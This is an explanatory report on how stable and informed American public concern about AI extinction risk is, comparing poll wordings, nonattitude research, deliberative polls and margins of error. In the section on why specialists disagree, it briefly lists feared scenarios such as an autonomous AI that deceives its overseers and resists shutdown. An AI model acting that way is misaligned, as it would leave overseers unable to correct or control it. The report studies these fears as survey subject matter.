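# How stable and informed is public concern about AI extinction risk?

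## The claim to be judged and the ideas needed to judge it

Extinction risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the chance that AI causes the death of all humans. Pollsters have asked the public about it regularly since 2023, and politicians and campaigners now cite the answers as grounds for legislation. By late 2026 they had settled on the argument that governments must act because most people fear that AI could end humanity.

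In September 2026, that argument moved towards the centre of American politics. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from the AI company Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Several of his former colleagues publicly agreed. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) described dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, calling for urgent action within days, while Republican leaders in the House gave no sign that they considered the matter urgent.

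Polls then added a democratic argument to the case by showing that most Americans were worried. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reports the figure in its headline alongside a demand from Chris Van Hollen, a Democratic senator, to "pump the brakes" until rules exist. Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

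Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill on 3 September that would permanently ban superintelligence, roughly AI that surpasses human intelligence, and pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has written safety rules. Penalties would include up to 20 years in prison, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by Sanders' office. Data for Progress, a polling firm, put the proposal to a sample of just over 1,300 likely voters. Common Dreams reported that 68% supported it and 25% opposed it, and that even among Republicans 63% supported it.

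This last result is unusually direct evidence of public opinion, because the question concerned an actual bill. Other uses of polls are looser. Sanders, in *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, cites poll figures in arguing that "Congress must act". Those figures cover jobs, data centres, regulation and whether AI will do more harm than good, but not fear of extinction. On extinction he relies on two prominent AI scientists, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. In 2025 Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban, said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". His institute's poll had found 5% in favour of the present unregulated development, so the 95% appears to be everyone who gave any other answer. The same poll found that 64% wanted superintelligence to wait for scientific agreement on its safety.

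### Five claims in one sentence

"Most people fear that AI could end humanity, so governments must act" contains at least five claims:

- People hold this view, and held it before an interviewer raised the subject.
- The view lasts, so that the same people would give much the same answer some months later.
- It is informed, in that people know something of what AI can do and why specialists disagree.
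- It matters to them when they weigh it against other things they want from a government.
- It supports a specific policy, and not merely the feeling that somebody should do something.

A voter may have a firm and well-informed belief that AI is dangerous and still choose a candidate on rent and hospital waiting times. Political scientists call the importance a person gives an issue, relative to other issues, its salience, and on AI the gap between belief and salience can be wide. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported a survey of 3,008 registered voters from late May and early June 2026. About 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. "Don't care" is too strong, because someone who puts the cost of living and health care first may still care a good deal about a third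 issue, and because the fieldwork ended three months before Coxon resigned. Still, a politician who assumed that the 27% were waiting to vote for action on AI would have been badly wrong.

Worry about AI is an equally uncertain guide to which policies people support. For *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between pairs of policies. They preferred mandatory safety standards to a ban on systems more powerful than today's by 66% to 21%. The institute campaigns for public oversight of AI and has no obvious reason to play down support for strong measures. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted AI development slowed but not stopped. These results need not contradict the 68% support for the Sanders and Casar bill, because Data for Progress asked voters about a single proposal, whereas the AI Policy Institute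 offered a milder alternative to the ban. Plenty of people will support a strict measure on its own but choose a less drastic one when it is offered.

Politicians hope to get a mandate from such figures, meaning a justified claim that the public has authorised a particular course of action. Sanders openly appeals to this idea when he writes that "the future of AI must be decided by the American people." An accurate percentage can still fall well short of a mandate, and theorists disagree about what more is needed.

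### What the polls ask about, and why specialists disagree

In extinction-risk polls, pollsters ask the public how worried they are that AI will wipe out humanity, or how likely they think it is, and offer a short scale of answers. Many pollsters ask about something wider, such as catastrophe or loss of control. Researchers who take the risk seriously expect AI to become far more capable than people and doubt that anyone knows how to control such a system. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists dangers including AI that helps someone make a biological weapon, an autonomous system that deceives its overseers and resists shutdown, and AI that improves AI faster than humans can follow. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%, and Hinton has said 10% to 20%. Anthropic's chief executive,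 Dario Amodei, gives a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which is a wider outcome. These numbers are personal judgements, because there is no precedent from which to measure a frequency. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, rejects the whole argument, and in Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026) he calls extinction fears "extremely destructive" as well as wrong. According to Capacity, his reasons are that AI tools still reason poorly, that researchers have a long record of expecting human-level machines too soon, and that company chiefs gain from talking up their products. His point about reasoning, made in May 2026, has held up less well than the others, because by September Axios was reporting a year of great leaps in AI's autonomy and in its ability to speed up AI research.

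### Where a survey answer comes from

Few people have needed to work out a view on human extinction, but most will answer when an interviewer asks for one, because answering is easy and "I don't know" can feel like an admission of ignorance. An answer from someone who had no opinion before the interviewer asked is called a nonattitude. The classic account of this problem is *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), by the political scientist Philip Converse. He had interviews with the same Americans from 1956, 1958 and 1960. On some policy questions their answers changed so much, with so little overall trend, that he concluded many of them had no opinion and were answering more or less at random. Nonattitudes aren't lies, but each one counts as much in a published percentage as the answer of someone who has worried about AI for years.

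John Zaller argues in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) that people have too many ideas about an issue rather than too few. These ideas, which he calls considerations, are reasons that might tip people one way or the other, and they often conflict. In his account, people receive more messages from politics and the media the more attention they pay. They accept most of these messages and resist one only when they know enough to notice that it clashes with their values or loyalties. When an interviewer asks a question, they sample whatever considerations come to mind at that moment and answer with a rough average, rather than recalling a stored opinion.

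Suppose a pollster asks a woman whether her town is a good place to live. She knows ten relevant things about it, six good and four bad. Three come to mind at random, and she answers with the majority. Of the 120 possible sets of three, 80 contain at least two good points, so she will say yes two times in three. If the pollster asks again a few months later, the probability that her two answers match is (2/3)² + (1/3)², or five in nine, even if what she knows hasn't changed. In a town full of people like her, every poll would show about 67% satisfied, but about 44% of residents would change their answer between any two polls. If the pollster instead asks her just after a traffic jam, one of the bad points is certain to come to mind. She will then say yes only if the other two are both good, so her chance of saying yes falls from two in three to 15 in 36, or about 42%, although the town hasn't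 changed.

The numbers are invented, but the mechanism is directly relevant to the polls of September 2026. Axios reported that Coxon's post had more than 110 million views on X by the second week of that month, so people polled soon afterwards may have had an alarming consideration fresh in mind. Their answers may still be informative. If Zaller is right about a respondent, the answer reflects a real mixture of hopes and fears, together with whatever the news and the question have just brought to mind, whereas if Converse is right, it carries no information about what that person thinks of AI. In Quinnipiac University's September poll, 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March despite the headlines. As with the satisfied town, though, a steady total could hide many people changing their answers in both directions.

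### Raw and considered opinion

Raw opinion is what people say in a survey without any preparation. Considered opinion is what they say after balanced information and discussion. It can still be mistaken, since "considered" means only that people had a fair chance to think.

James Fishkin, now at Stanford University, began to develop the deliberative poll in the late 1980s because he thought that ordinary polls capture people at their least reflective. One vote among millions will hardly ever decide an outcome, so voters have little reason to study policy questions, and many of the opinions they give pollsters are unexamined. Fishkin wanted to know what the public would think if it had a good opportunity to consider an issue. In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a recruited sample, give the participants balanced briefing papers, have them talk in small moderated groups and question competing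 experts, and then survey them again. He ran the first one in Britain in 1994.

People's answers to poll questions can change a lot after they deliberate. Bzdek's *Can deliberation save democracy?* describes a deliberative poll that brought 523 Americans to Dallas in September 2019. Among the Republicans, support for forcing undocumented immigrants to return home fell from 79% to 40%. Among the Democrats, support for a government bond for every newborn fell from 62% to 21% after participants discussed its cost. Democrats and Republicans moved closer together on 22 of the 26 most partisan proposals.

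We can't assume that deliberation would change opinions about AI extinction as much. The Dallas participants could learn fairly hard facts, such as that undocumented immigrants pay sales and payroll taxes, but briefing papers on extinction have to report a disagreement among experts that no available fact resolves. Every deliberative poll is also limited because only the few hundred people who attend the weekend come away with a considered opinion. The result is an estimate of what the public would think under conditions that most people will never experience, and a government that cites it should say so.

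A citizens' assembly is similar to a deliberative poll in many ways, but it produces recommendations instead of survey results. Organisers use a lottery to recruit a small group, typically 100 to 150 people, balanced to resemble the population. The members study a question over several days, often spread across a number of weekends, then write recommendations and adopt them by consensus or by vote. Participants in a deliberative poll never have to agree on anything, because each fills in a questionnaire privately and the organisers compare the answers before and after. An assembly can therefore produce reasons, conditions and compromises that no questionnaire would elicit. However, its sample is smaller and its text is negotiated, so confident speakers may have had more than their share of influence.

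### Who answers, and the margin of error

All these methods depend on who takes part. For a probability panel, the pollster draws people at random from a list that covers nearly the whole population, usually home addresses, so that every adult has a known chance of selection and nobody can volunteer. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a panel of this type, with 1,320 American adults. An opt-in panel consists of people who signed up to take surveys. The pollster fills quotas for age, sex, race and region, then gives extra weight to answers from underrepresented groups. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) used an opt-in panel and also weighted for internet use, which was sensible because people who answer online surveys may well be more comfortable with AI than other people. Weighting can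 correct only for differences that the pollster thought of and measured.

The margin of error describes the luck of the draw. For a result near 50%, and at the usual 95% level of confidence, it is about

1.96 × √(D × 0.25 / n)

where n is the number of respondents and D, the design effect, allows for the precision that weighting costs. With 1,330 respondents and a design effect of 1.68, Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026) gives ±3.5 percentage points. In about 95 of 100 such surveys, in other words, the result would fall within 3.5 points of what the pollster would have found by putting the same question to everybody. Pollsters often quote a margin for web panels too, as in AI Policy Institute's *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* (2026), which reports 2.1 points for 3,969 likely voters. Where the respondents are volunteers, the formula holds only if weighting has removed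 every relevant difference between them and everyone else.

A poll's margin of error does not account for the effect of question wording. The AI Policy Institute reported a margin of ±4.2 points for its June survey, but support for federal oversight of advanced AI ranged from 59% to 78% across eight wordings of the question. This report therefore examines wording first, since a percentage means little without knowing what people were asked. It then examines whether respondents had an opinion before the interview, whether that opinion lasts, what they know, how new information changes their views, and how much the concern matters to them compared with other things. The next part covers the evidence from deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies on AI, along with an attempt to estimate how an informed public would judge extinction risk. The question of a mandate comes last because the answer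 depends on how much of the public's concern has survived the earlier checks.

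## Comparing the questions behind different percentages

Polls published between August 2025 and September 2026 put the share of Americans who fear extinction by AI anywhere from 16% to 73%. These results hardly contradict one another, because the pollsters asked different questions. Some asked whether AI could threaten humanity, and others whether it will destroy humanity. Most offered a scale of worry or likelihood, but one let people pick three disasters from a list.

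The 73% comes from Quinnipiac University's September poll. The 63% in Common Dreams' headline comes from a poll that the London firm Public First ran for Politico in the same month. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) gives the breakdown. Late in 2025, Yahoo and the polling firm YouGov asked Americans about a blunter statement, "AI will destroy humanity", and Android Central reported that 53% called it somewhat or very likely. YouGov's survey of February and March 2026 asked about technology in general and found 41% concerned. The list of disasters appeared in YouGov's August 2025 survey, where 16% chose AI.

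Two other surveys let people answer in their own words. The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch organisation that campaigns to raise awareness of such risks, asked people to name possible causes of human extinction, and 24% named AI. In the other survey, conducted in the UK, 9% did. Quotation marks in the table show the pollsters' exact wording.

| Poll | Question | Answers offered | Fieldwork and sample | Result |
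|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University | "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" | Very, somewhat, not so or not at all concerned | Released 30 September 2026; US adults | 38% very and 35% somewhat concerned: 73% |
| Politico and Public First, in The Express Tribune | How great a risk there is that advanced AI could destroy humanity | Levels of risk, among them "almost certain", "significant" and moderate | 13–15 September 2026; 2,064 US adults, online | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate: 63% |
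| Yahoo and YouGov, in Android Central | How likely it is that "AI will destroy humanity" | A scale including very and somewhat likely | Late 2025; Americans | 53% very or somewhat likely |
| YouGov | How concerned people are that a technology will end the human race | Very, somewhat, not very or not at all concerned | 18 February–1 March 2026; 2,177 US adult citizens, opt-in panel | 14% very and 26% somewhat concerned: 41% after rounding |
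| YouGov | Which dangers are "the most likely to cause human extinction" | Eleven named causes, "other" and "don't know"; up to three choices | 14–16 August 2025; 1,128 US adult citizens, opt-in panel | 16% robots or AI; 55% nuclear war |
| Existential Risk Observatory | Possible causes of human extinction | None; own words | Members of the public | 24% named AI |
| UK survey | Possible causes of human extinction | None; own words | British public | 9% named AI |

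### Concern, possibility and prediction

Quinnipiac's question was easy to agree with. The 73% includes anyone who was at least somewhat concerned that AI "could potentially threaten" human survival, wording that expresses possibility twice and doesn't mention deaths. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% can consistently say they are very concerned, just as most of us would be very concerned about a 1% chance that our plane will crash. But the same person wouldn't predict that AI is likely to destroy humanity.

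The difference in wording surely explains some of the 20-point gap between Quinnipiac's result and Yahoo's, but news events and sampling may also have contributed. Coxon's resignation and the alarm in Congress came between the two polls. Quinnipiac calls randomly generated telephone numbers, as Roser (2026) notes in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, while YouGov questions volunteers online. Only an experiment that gave the two wordings to random halves of one sample could separate the effect of the words from the effect of the news.

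Careful writers can also treat concern as belief. Roser reports the Quinnipiac question in full and then concludes that 73% of Americans believe there is a risk that AI could threaten humanity's survival. It is reasonable to infer that the 73% who were concerned believe there is a risk, but some of the 14% who were "not so concerned" presumably believe so too, and think it small or distant. The share who see some risk is therefore probably higher than 73%, and the share who expect extinction is certainly lower.

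The 73% figure also doesn't show what danger people had in mind. In the same poll, Quinnipiac asked whether people were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing so, and 52% chose humans while 33% chose AI agents. Someone who pictured a terrorist with an AI-designed virus and someone who pictured a machine that resists shutdown may both have answered "very concerned", although they would want different laws. In a CBS News poll that month, most Americans also worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, but harm is a much wider category than extinction. Even "destroy humanity" is ambiguous, because a respondent might take it to mean the collapse of civilisation or the loss of whatever makes us human, either of which could leave billions of people alive.

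### Where the line falls

Politico's majority depends on counting the 26% of Americans who called the risk "moderate". Without them, 37% saw a significant risk or worse, and only 17% chose "almost certain". The question was whether AI could destroy humanity, so some of the 17% may have been almost certain that it will, and others only that it is possible.

*The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026), Futurism's article on the Politico poll, leaves out all of this. The published answers are about the size of a risk, not terror. Common Dreams' "fear" is milder but also substitutes an emotion for a judgment about risk. Someone who sees a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity may be frightened, or may have picked the middle of the scale without much thought.

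Words such as "moderate" and "somewhat likely" also hide large differences in probability. Rethink Priorities, a think tank that studies public attitudes, avoided them by asking Americans for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The most common answer was about 1%, but the median was about 15%, meaning that about half of respondents gave that figure or a higher one. A journalist could accurately report either result, but the second would sound much more alarming.

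### YouGov's check on its own question

YouGov ran an early test of question wording in April 2023, just after more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing certain large AI systems. It first asked 20,810 American adults how likely AI was to overtake human intelligence. It next asked whether they supported a pause, quoting the phrase "profound risks to society and humanity" from the letter. It then asked how concerned they were that AI would end the human race, and 46% said they were very (19%) or somewhat (27%) concerned.

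Readers could fairly suspect that YouGov had frightened people first and then measured their fear. YouGov took up some of the comments it received from journalists and on social media and ran a second poll, of 1,000 adult citizens, from 7 to 11 April. It made these changes:

- It dropped the question about AI overtaking human intelligence, and moved the question about a pause to after the one about extinction.
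- It began by asking how likely humanity was to end within 10, 100, 1,000 and a million years, and how concerned people were about that, whatever the cause.
- It listed AI alongside eight other possible causes of extinction.
- It asked how likely AI was to end humanity, with "impossible" among the answers, and put the question about concern only to people who had not chosen "impossible".

Ten per cent chose "impossible". Of the whole sample, 18% were very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned, so the total was again 46%.

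One sensible set of changes by YouGov left the total roughly where it was in the spring of 2023. This rules out the simplest objection, that the 46% was an artefact of the letter's alarming language. The order of questions could still matter, because YouGov made all its changes at once and some may have cancelled others out. Dropping the alarming introduction could have lowered concern, while asking several questions in a row about the end of humanity could have raised it. The second poll also had a margin of error of about three points.

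The second poll also produced an odd result. When YouGov asked about human extinction in general, before mentioning any cause, 43% were at least somewhat concerned. Yet 46% were then concerned about extinction by AI, 52% by climate change, 53% by a pandemic and 66% by nuclear weapons. Only 17% were unconcerned about every one of the nine causes, which means that 83% were concerned about at least one. Taken as judgements of risk these answers cannot all be right, since extinction by AI is a kind of extinction and cannot be more probable than extinction itself:

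P(extinction by AI) ≤ P(extinction by any cause)

YouGov identified this as an example of the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to judge a detailed story more probable than a vaguer one that includes it. It might happen because, in Zaller's account, people answer survey questions by averaging whatever considerations come to mind. "The end of the human race" brings little to mind, whereas "nuclear weapons" brings up Hiroshima and the war in Ukraine. Naming AI in a question probably has a similar effect, which may partly explain why fewer people expressed concern in response to a 2026 question about "a technology" than to either of YouGov's 2023 questions about AI.

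YouGov asked about both likelihood and concern, and the answers can differ considerably. For AI they were close, with 44% calling extinction likely and 46% concerned. But 62% thought an act of God likely to wipe out humanity and only 42% were concerned about it, perhaps because some believers expect the end of the world and aren't afraid of it. AI ranked above an asteroid impact for concern and below it for likelihood. At the low end of the list, 25% were at least somewhat concerned that an alien invasion would end the human race. This figure is useful to compare with AI's 46% because it suggests how readily people will say they are concerned about something when a pollster brings it up.

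YouGov ran a proper experiment on the question about a pause, giving each respondent one of three wordings at random. Support was 57% for a bare question, 61% for the original version with the letter's warning, and 60% for a version that added the critics' reply. YouGov concluded that wording had little effect, but the experiment was too small to show that. With about 333 people per version and support near 60%, the margin of error on the difference between two versions is

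1.96 × √(2 × 0.24 / 333) ≈ 0.074

or about 7.4 points, before allowing for weighting. A real effect of five points could easily have gone unnoticed. Meanwhile the original wording had found 69% support in the first poll and found only 61% in the second. The words were the same, but the first poll had taken place closer to the letter's release, in a different sample and with different questions before it. Context can matter as much as wording.

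### Rethink Priorities' replication

On 14 April 2023, three days after YouGov finished, Rethink Priorities asked Americans its own versions of these questions. In *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, Elsey and Moss (2023) analysed 2,444 responses from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and adjusted them statistically to match the adult population. They thought "concerned" was ambiguous, because a respondent might mean that the outcome is probable, that it would be terrible, that she feels anxious about it, or some mixture of these.

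Elsey and Moss asked about feelings and likelihood separately. They found that 72% of Americans worried only a little or not at all in their daily lives about the negative effects of AI, and fewer than 10% worried a lot. The question covered negative effects of every kind, so worry about extinction alone is unlikely to have been higher. Elsey and Moss warned that readers who see a large percentage for concern may assume the public feels strong emotion, which would have been a mistake in 2023.

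Elsey and Moss also asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction within set periods. Only 9% thought it at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22% within 50 years. In YouGov's second poll, which gave no date, 44% had called it very or somewhat likely. The difference between 9% and 22% isolates the effect of the time horizon, because the same people answered both questions on the same scale. The difference between 22% and 44% is harder to interpret. YouGov's undated question covers the more distant future, but Elsey and Moss also offered "slightly likely" as an answer. People who thought the risk small but real could choose that and not be counted in the 22%, whereas in YouGov's poll they may have settled for "somewhat likely".

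The time horizon has a similar effect in questions about human extinction that don't mention AI. In YouGov's 2023 poll, 18% thought the human race was at least somewhat likely to end within a decade, and 51% thought so for within a millennium. A politician who cites a poll as a reason to act this year needs a near-term figure, but most pollsters don't ask for one.

Elsey and Moss also considered whether people were hiding their real views for fear of sounding unhinged or naive. They asked respondents to guess what share of Americans thought extinction by AI within 10 years was at least moderately likely, on the theory that people are franker about others than about themselves. The average guess was 18% and the median 13%, while 9% of respondents said they held this view themselves. Some people may have understated their fears, but they may equally have guessed badly at an unfamiliar kind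 of question, and the survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

The description of AI in a question can matter too. Early in 2023, Monmouth University asked Americans whether AI would do more good or more harm, describing it as computers that can think for themselves. Only 9% expected more good, and 41% expected more harm. Elsey and Moss asked a similar question without that description, and 48% expected more good and 31% more harm. They suspected that "think for themselves" had made people think of hostile machines. But they also offered more answer options, and wording does not explain every gap between the two surveys. Both asked nearly the same question about whether a federal agency should regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, yet Monmouth found 55% in favour and Elsey and Moss estimated 70%.

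That June, Rethink Priorities instead asked Americans how far they agreed with a one-sentence statement published by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation. The statement, signed by many prominent AI researchers and company chiefs, said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", on a par with the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 59% agreed and 26% disagreed. When the AI Policy Institute put much the same proposition to voters in 2023, 70% agreed.

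Seven weeks before that 59%, the same think tank had found that 22% considered extinction by AI at least moderately likely within 50 years. Both figures can be accurate, because people can reasonably want governments to work on an unlikely disaster, as they do with asteroids. But agreement may also be inflated, because the statement presents only one side of the argument and gains authority by mentioning nuclear war and pandemics, and some people tend to agree with whatever a pollster reads out. The 26% who disagreed are also hard to interpret. When Rethink Priorities asked people who rejected the statement why, only 23.4% denied that AI would cause extinction. Many thought other threats were more urgent or that AI might become dangerous later, and 8.8% thought humans would keep it under control. The split between 59% and 26% therefore doesn't show how many people expect extinction and how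 many dismiss it.

### Lists and open questions

When people have to choose among dangers, far fewer name AI. Elsey and Moss asked for the single most likely cause of human extinction, and 4% chose AI, against 42% for nuclear war and 8% for a pandemic. YouGov's August 2025 survey, two years later, allowed up to three choices, and 16% chose AI. Nuclear war, climate change, a pandemic and an asteroid all ranked ahead of it.

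These figures measure rank, so the other 84% may include many people who worry about AI but worry more about three other things. Having people choose from a list can also distort comparisons between groups. In the August 2025 survey, 18% of Republicans and 12% of Democrats chose AI, but this doesn't necessarily mean Republicans were more afraid of it, because 56% of Democrats used one of their three choices for climate change, compared with 12% of Republicans. Democrats also chose a pandemic more often. Elsey and Moss noticed the same pattern in 2023, when some Republicans who didn't choose climate change seemed to choose AI instead. When people rate each danger separately, Democrats have recently been more worried about AI than Republicans. In the Politico poll, 70% of Kamala Harris's voters saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 60% of Donald Trump's. Opinion may also have changed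 between these polls, so the question format may not explain the whole reversal.

An open question tests whether people think of AI without being prompted. This is a demanding standard, but a good one for some purposes because the question doesn't suggest the answer. The Existential Risk Observatory's 24% and the UK survey's 9% are probably the best guide to how many people already connect AI with human extinction, though two surveys in different places can't establish the number. People who don't mention AI may still worry about it, just as many people asked what might kill them would forget to mention falling downstairs, even if they are careful on stairs. Open questions therefore underestimate how many people would worry about AI after a moment's thought. Closed questions about AI overestimate how many were already worried, because they include people who only became concerned when asked.

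### AI researchers and the same effects

AI researchers' answers also shift with the wording of a question, so such shifts are weak evidence that the public is uninformed. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports a survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, in which different groups received different versions of a question. One version asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and the median answer was 5%. Another specified that the cause would be human inability to control advanced AI, and the median was 10%. Both versions included outcomes other than extinction, but the second covered only one way the outcome in the first could happen, so its probability should have been no higher. YouGov found the same pattern among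 the public.

Their forecasts of progress varied even more. The researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. When Grace and colleagues asked when every occupation would become fully automatable, the date for a 50% chance was 2116. The two questions aren't identical, but it is hard to see why the true answers would be almost 70 years apart.

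We should expect wording effects of this size when pollsters ask people to turn a general sense of danger into a number or a point on a scale. Finding out how much the public knows about AI requires a separate test of knowledge.

### What survives rewording

If single figures are so fragile, the natural remedy is to look for results that hold up across many wordings. Roser did this for general attitudes to AI, comparing five American surveys from 2026, all based on random samples:

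- The Pew Research Center found 52% more concerned than excited about AI and 9% more excited than concerned, with 37% taking the middle answer.
- Quinnipiac's March poll found that 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, and 34% more good than harm.
- In the survey by Ipsos, 17% called AI extremely bad for society and 2% extremely good.
- Surveys by Gallup and the Annenberg Public Policy Center also found more negative views than positive ones, and only 9% in Gallup's chose the positive answer.

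Negative views of AI outnumber positive ones in all of these surveys, but by different margins: nearly six to one in Pew's and about 1.6 to one in Quinnipiac's. A campaigner can safely say that more Americans are negative than positive about AI, but should be wary of saying by how much. In 2023, surveys by Monmouth and Rethink Priorities differed even on which view was more common.

Roser's comparison covers attitudes to AI in general, and no one has assembled a matching set of high-quality surveys on extinction. He left out opt-in polls because they can be very inaccurate. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, but Pew found 3% when it asked a random sample. Careless or joking respondents most distort estimates of rare and extreme opinions, and on some questions concern about AI extinction is one of these. In YouGov's 2025 list, 3% of Americans,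 and 6% of those under 30, named a zombie apocalypse among the most likely causes of human extinction. Careless or joking answers may also account for a few points of the 16% for AI.

Some findings about extinction hold across very different wordings. Nuclear war came first or joint first among specific dangers in both YouGov lists and the Rethink Priorities list. Younger people are more worried about AI than older people. In YouGov's 2023 poll, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about extinction by AI, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. Elsey and Moss found the same age pattern when asking how likely extinction by AI was within fixed periods, and in YouGov's 2025 list, 21% of the youngest group and 11% of the oldest chose AI. A large share of the public expresses concern whenever a pollster names AI and offers a scale, but far fewer predict extinction soon or put AI at the top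 of a list. This is the most important finding for the argument that governments must act because most people are afraid. Jain's finding that 27% thought extinction by AI likely is consistent with it.

### Reading a new poll

The following steps take a few minutes and will catch most misreadings:

1. Find the pollster's own release and read the question in full, together with the questions that came before it.
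2. Identify the outcome. "Extinction" is narrower than "catastrophe", "harm" or a "threat to survival", and a question without a date covers the next thousand years.
3. Decide whether the answers measure likelihood, worry or agreement with a statement, and don't translate one into another.
4. See which answers the headline adds together, then look at the strongest answer by itself.
5. Check whether the pollster named AI, included it in a list or waited for people to bring it up. If the same poll asked about other dangers, compare AI with those.
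6. Note the dates and how the pollster found the respondents.
7. Infer a change in opinion only from polls that used the same words in the same setting.

The headline about terrified Americans was based on an online survey of American adults in mid-September 2026, during a week of alarming news. In that survey, 37% saw a significant or almost certain risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity at some unspecified time, and another 26% saw a moderate risk.

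## Checking whether respondents had an opinion before they were asked

Converse needed three rounds of interviews to find nonattitudes. Survey researchers have since developed ways to find them in a single survey, mostly by adding a question or a second version of an existing one.

### Opinions on invented laws

In 1947 Sam Gill, a market researcher, reported that 70% of the people he surveyed held an opinion on the Metallic Metals Act, which did not exist. He gave them four opinions to choose from, including that the act would be a good move for the United States and that it was of no value at all. The story became a classic, but Gill never said how many people he asked or how hard the interviewers pressed them. Decades later, Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser, two specialists in survey questions, looked for the documentation, found none, and treated the result as an anecdote.

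Better evidence came in 1980, when George Bishop and colleagues at the University of Cincinnati reported that about a third of people took a side when asked about an imaginary Public Affairs Act. Schuman and Presser asked about the Agricultural Trade Act and the Monetary Control Act, which were real but almost unknown, and again about a third gave an opinion. In both experiments, the share fell to around one in ten when interviewers first gave people the chance to say they had no opinion.

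Sturgis and Smith (2010), in *Fictitious issues revisited*, asked people in Britain about the same two names, presented as bills before Parliament. Only 15% took a side on the Monetary Control Bill and 11% on the Agricultural Trade Bill, but another fifth to a quarter chose "neither support nor oppose", many of them probably to avoid admitting ignorance. People who said they were interested in politics were more likely to give an opinion on a bill that didn't exist, and on the trade bill the effect was stronger when the interviewer had asked about their interest first. Having just claimed to follow politics, they may have felt obliged to have a view. A pollster who begins by asking how closely people follow AI news could produce the same effect.

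Labour supporters were more likely than others to back the Agricultural Trade Bill, so the answers weren't random. Sturgis and Smith suspect these supporters guessed that the bill was about aid and debt in poor countries, a topic in the news at the time, and answered according to their politics. Someone who has never thought about AI causing extinction could likewise answer a question about "advanced AI" from a general feeling about technology companies or a half-remembered film.

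People usually guess quickly. In *Pseudo-Opinions in Online Surveys*, Andersen, Mayerl and colleagues (2023) asked 1,288 people in Germany whether their opinion of various organisations, six of them invented, was mostly positive or mostly negative. When there was no "don't know" button, 59% gave an opinion on the World Space Agency and about 40% on the Herbert Schmaar Foundation, whose name gives almost no clue to what it might do. People took about three seconds on average to judge an invented organisation, and faster answers were more likely to be opinions than admissions of ignorance.

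YouGov's 2023 extinction poll listed alien invasion, which is close to an invented issue, though some respondents who expressed concern about it may sincerely fear aliens.

### Offering a way out

Andersen and colleagues showed a random half of their respondents a "don't know" button. The other half could skip a question by clicking "continue", but weren't told they could. The table leaves out the Herbert Schmaar Foundation because only about 8% of respondents had an opinion on it when shown the button.

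| Invented organisation | Gave an opinion, no button | Gave an opinion, with button | Positive share of opinions, no button | Positive share of opinions, with button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental Court | 85% | 63% | 80% | 76% |
| Coastal Aid Agency | 78% | 41% | 83% | 78% |
| Prague Energy Transition Initiative | 65% | 22% | 66% | 64% |
| German Nuclear Forum | 66% | 24% | 50% | 50% |
| World Space Agency | 59% | 21% | 66% | 67% |

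The "don't know" button removed up to two-thirds of the opinions but hardly changed the balance between positive and negative ones, so a pollster can't detect nonattitudes by checking whether the balance looks sensible. The button also doesn't remove all nonattitudes, since 63% still gave an opinion of a court that doesn't exist.

The effect is large on real subjects too. Schuman and Presser asked Americans whether their local courts were too harsh or not harsh enough with criminals. According to the publisher Rosenfeld Media, 6.8% volunteered that they didn't know. When the question also offered the option of not having enough information about the courts to say, 29.0% chose it. Some of them may have had an opinion but not wanted to reveal it or bothered to recall it. Offering the option can therefore understate how many people have a view, while leaving it out overstates the number.

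The available figures suggest that few people have declined to answer questions about extinction. In Quinnipiac University's September 2026 poll, 73% were concerned and 14% were "not so concerned". The remaining 13% included those who were not concerned at all, so fewer than 13% can have said they didn't know. When Rethink Priorities asked 2,407 Americans in June 2023 whether they agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement, 12% were neutral and only about 3% gave no answer on the scale. When it asked the same people whether they supported or opposed the statement, 18% were neutral, half as many again.

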